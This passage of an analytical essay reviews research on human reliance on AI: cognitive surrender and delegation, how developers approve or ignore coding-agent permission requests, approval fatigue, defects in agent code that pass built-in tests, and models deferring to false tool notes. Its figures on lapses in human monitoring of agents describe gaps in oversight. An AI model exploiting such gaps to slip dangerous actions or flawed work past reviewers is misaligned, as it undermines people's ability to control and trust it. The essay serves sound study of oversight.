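The 79.8 per cent figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. If those who didn't consult it did as well as people working alone, those who consulted it got about 19 per cent of these puzzles right, compared with 46 per cent for people working alone. On that estimate, the chatbot still had a large effect, leading about 27 in every 100 users into an error, but most of the others who followed it would have been wrong anyway.

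Following the chatbot may also have been reasonable at first. Shaw and Nave concealed how often it would be wrong, and people who had found chatbots good at short puzzles had some reason to accept its answers.

Another of their experiments, with 450 people, helps to distinguish trust in the chatbot from lack of effort. Half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They still followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected 42 per cent of them, compared with 20 per cent for the other participants. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they hadn't just become suspicious of it. Many could evidently spot a wrong answer when they had a reason to try. Because the payment and the feedback came together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

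Shaw and Nave argue that surrender goes beyond automation bias, which they say concerns specific errors of omission and commission. Automation bias can mean that, but Mosier and Skitka's original definition also covers someone who accepts a chatbot's solution to a puzzle without working it out themselves. Surrender also differs from overreliance, because Shaw and Nave accept that it can be sensible when the system is better than the person.

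The new part of their idea is that people take the answer as their own, but the evidence for this is indirect. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, and people without it at 65 per cent. The chatbot was right about half the time, so having it raised average accuracy by only about five points, which did not justify a 12-point rise in confidence. But people may be confident because they think the machine is right, without believing they did the reasoning. The evidence for surrender is also mainly that people's accuracy rose and fell with the chatbot's. People who read its explanation carefully and found it convincing would have produced the same result.

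### Cognitive delegation

"Cognitive delegation" concerns what happens to people over months of use. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, use it for the gradual outsourcing of reasoning to an AI, and contrast it with amplification, in which the person and the AI do better together and the person's own skill survives. Their most useful measure is the rate at which unaided performance changes:

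drift = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) / time between the tests.

A doctor who scores 80 without AI in January and 74 in July has a drift in skill of −1 point a month. Complacency, automation bias and overreliance describe how someone uses a machine, and none of them requires a loss of skill. A person could follow an excellent system for years, never overrely on it, and still become unable to work without it.

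Another of their measures, the dependency ratio, is less successful. It divides the AI's performance alone by the performance of the person and AI together, and Di Santi and Florida interpret a value between 0.8 and 1 as a sign that the AI dominates. But the ratio compares only results, so it can't show whether the person relied on the AI. If a person and an AI are each right 90 per cent of the time and the person ignores the AI completely, the ratio is still 1. Di Santi and Florida tested their measures only in a computer simulation, so they offer a way to look for lost skill but no evidence yet of how often it happens.

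### Coding agents and the monitoring standard

Working with coding agents resembles the supervisory control studied in early research on complacency. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) adapts the engineer Thomas Sheridan's stages of supervisory control to this work. Developers plan the work, monitor the agent, review what it has done, and then either prompt it again or fix the problem by hand.

Leaving an agent unwatched is complacency only if some standard requires more watching. Leaving it alone for an hour may meet any sensible standard if it is working on a disposable copy of the code, but perhaps not if it has access to a customer database. The AI company Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a rough standard for the company's own agent, Claude Code. It recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to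 production infrastructure, the systems that customers are using.

By default, Claude Code used to ask permission before each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users turned these requests off entirely in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to stepping in when needed, and as a sign of active monitoring. The technology news site The Decoder gave the difference less weight, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

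There are reasons to share that doubt. Users who have turned off permission requests can no longer stop a bad step by refusing it, so they would have to interrupt more often to keep the same control. Experienced users may also give the agent more to do in each turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions, found about five actions per instruction when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. If new and experienced users differ in the same way, new users interrupt about once per 100 actions and experienced users about 0.75 times. This comparison is rough because the two reports classify users differently, but it shows that interruptions could become more frequent per turn and still become less frequent per action.

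Interrupting isn't always a sign of monitoring either. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Others happened because the agent was slow or the user already had enough help. The figures don't include how many of the agent's serious errors each group caught, which researchers would need to know to distinguish complacency from well-aimed monitoring.

A person monitoring an AI agent can focus on the actions that matter most. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of actions by agents using its models through its public API were irreversible. Someone who examined only those 8 actions in every 1,000 would approve almost everything unread, but might still be an excellent monitor.

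The best evidence on whether developers monitor like this is a survey of 203 of them in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). Sixty-four per cent often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The habit is less general than that total suggests, because the share for any single type ranged from 21 per cent, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36 per cent, for using the internet and connected tools. Developers were somewhat more careful with sensitive files.

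Among developers who carefully reviewed the finished code, 61 per cent often approved some type of agent action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of other developers, and the difference was not significant. Reviewing the code afterwards can't replace checking the action if the agent has already exposed a password. Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they didn't use more safeguards to compensate. This looks more like less checking overall than better-targeted checking, although the evidence comes from developers' own reports.

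### A dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic argues in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that approval becomes a habit, which it calls "approval fatigue". Users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes. The 97 per cent alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most requests are probably harmless and a perfect monitor would approve those too. The rejected plans show that users do scrutinise some of what the agent shows them.

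Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. One of the permission requests in each tester's session was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Anthropic's automatic checker, which now replaces most permission requests, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers might do better with their own files. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. But well-aimed monitoring does not easily explain such a low refusal rate, since someone monitoring the right things would look for dangerous commands.

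Refusals fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Complacency would explain this if testers stopped reading because they had seen so many harmless requests, but so would a vigilance decrement. Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment with a single failure could not separate these two explanations either. A third possibility is that the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. The term "approval fatigue" describes the decline but does not identify which of these caused it.

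### Checking the wrong thing

People can also check an agent's work and still miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the built-in tests did not detect. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions.

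In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, although they did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 cases the checking was generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 35 cases it produced evidence of the defect, but in five of those the participant did not recognise what the evidence meant. The Berlin students similarly opened the right readings but couldn't report them. In 79 per cent of the cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

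If complacency means not checking often enough, it explains few of these failures. The Berlin students had learned which readings to open, but these participants had to work out what could be wrong and devise a test for it, which takes knowledge as well as attention. Beginners resolved 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although the groups had only six and seven people respectively. Parasuraman and Manzey excluded errors caused by lack of knowledge from their model. With generative AI, such errors may be a large share of the total, since people often use it for work they could not do alone.

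One result does fit the model. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Failure seems to have made them more careful, as the model predicts, and a single success may have been enough to undo that effect. Only six people had the intervening task, so it is uncertain how quickly that care fades.

### Language models that defer to their tools

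In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) apply "automation bias" to language models themselves. They gave models pieces of code with notes from a static analyser (a program that examines code without running it) and had them judge whether the code contained a security flaw. Some notes were false, either reporting a safety check that the code lacked (a false assurance) or reporting that an existing check was missing (a false alarm).

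Across 11 model configurations and 16,572 judgements, false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. In their written answers, the models disputed false alarms much more often than false assurances, and an alarm often led a model to look for the supposedly missing check and find it.

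In the 2019 experiment on supervisory control, people also overlooked the automation's misses more often than its false alarms. In both settings, an alarm points to something specific that people can check. The similar results may still have different causes.

The easiest of the three meanings of automation bias to apply to a model is the extra errors made because of an aid. Liu and Gao could compare the model's judgements of the same code when it came with true notes, false notes or no notes, without needing a theory of what happens inside the model. The meaning that refers to a pattern of errors also applies, because the code in front of the model contradicted the false notes. The meaning that refers to a way of deciding is harder to apply. A person who accepts an aid's output saves the effort of searching, but the model already had all the code in its input, and nothing in these results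 shows that it was saving effort or had run short of attention. Liu and Gao also use the term "deference", which describes the behaviour without suggesting a human cause.

The difference matters when choosing a remedy. Telling the models to treat the notes sceptically did not reliably help, just as telling Skitka's students to verify did not. One model's accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points when it checked each note in a separate step and was then shown which notes had failed. A second model gained about half as much, and that gain was not statistically significant. Better rest or training in responsibility might help a human inspector, but neither has an obvious equivalent for a model.

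### Old terms or new ones

The main argument for new terms is that "automation bias" and "complacency" don't cover the gradual loss of a skill and weren't designed to describe a person who takes a machine's reasoning as their own. "Cognitive offloading" is also useful because it is neutral. Someone can say that a developer offloaded the typing to an agent without implying that this was a mistake, which is hard to do with "complacency" or "overreliance".

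Decades of research on the old concepts include experiments, failed predictions and disputes over measurement. A researcher who treats surrender as a new phenomenon may repeat the mistake of inferring a state of mind from errors alone. Medical researchers are using both old and new terms. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) uses the new phrase "false reliance" in its title and cites a randomised trial of "automation bias" among doctors trained in AI literacy.

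On present evidence, the old terms adequately describe the unread summary, the invented reference and the unwatched agent, as long as whoever uses them can state what the person should have checked. "Cognitive delegation" is worth keeping for changes in skill over time. "Cognitive surrender" still needs a test that distinguishes it from automation bias. Researchers could ask people a week later how they had solved each puzzle. If people who had copied the chatbot's answer claimed the reasoning behind it as their own more often than people who had copied from a printed answer key, "cognitive surrender" would describe something that "automation bias" does not.
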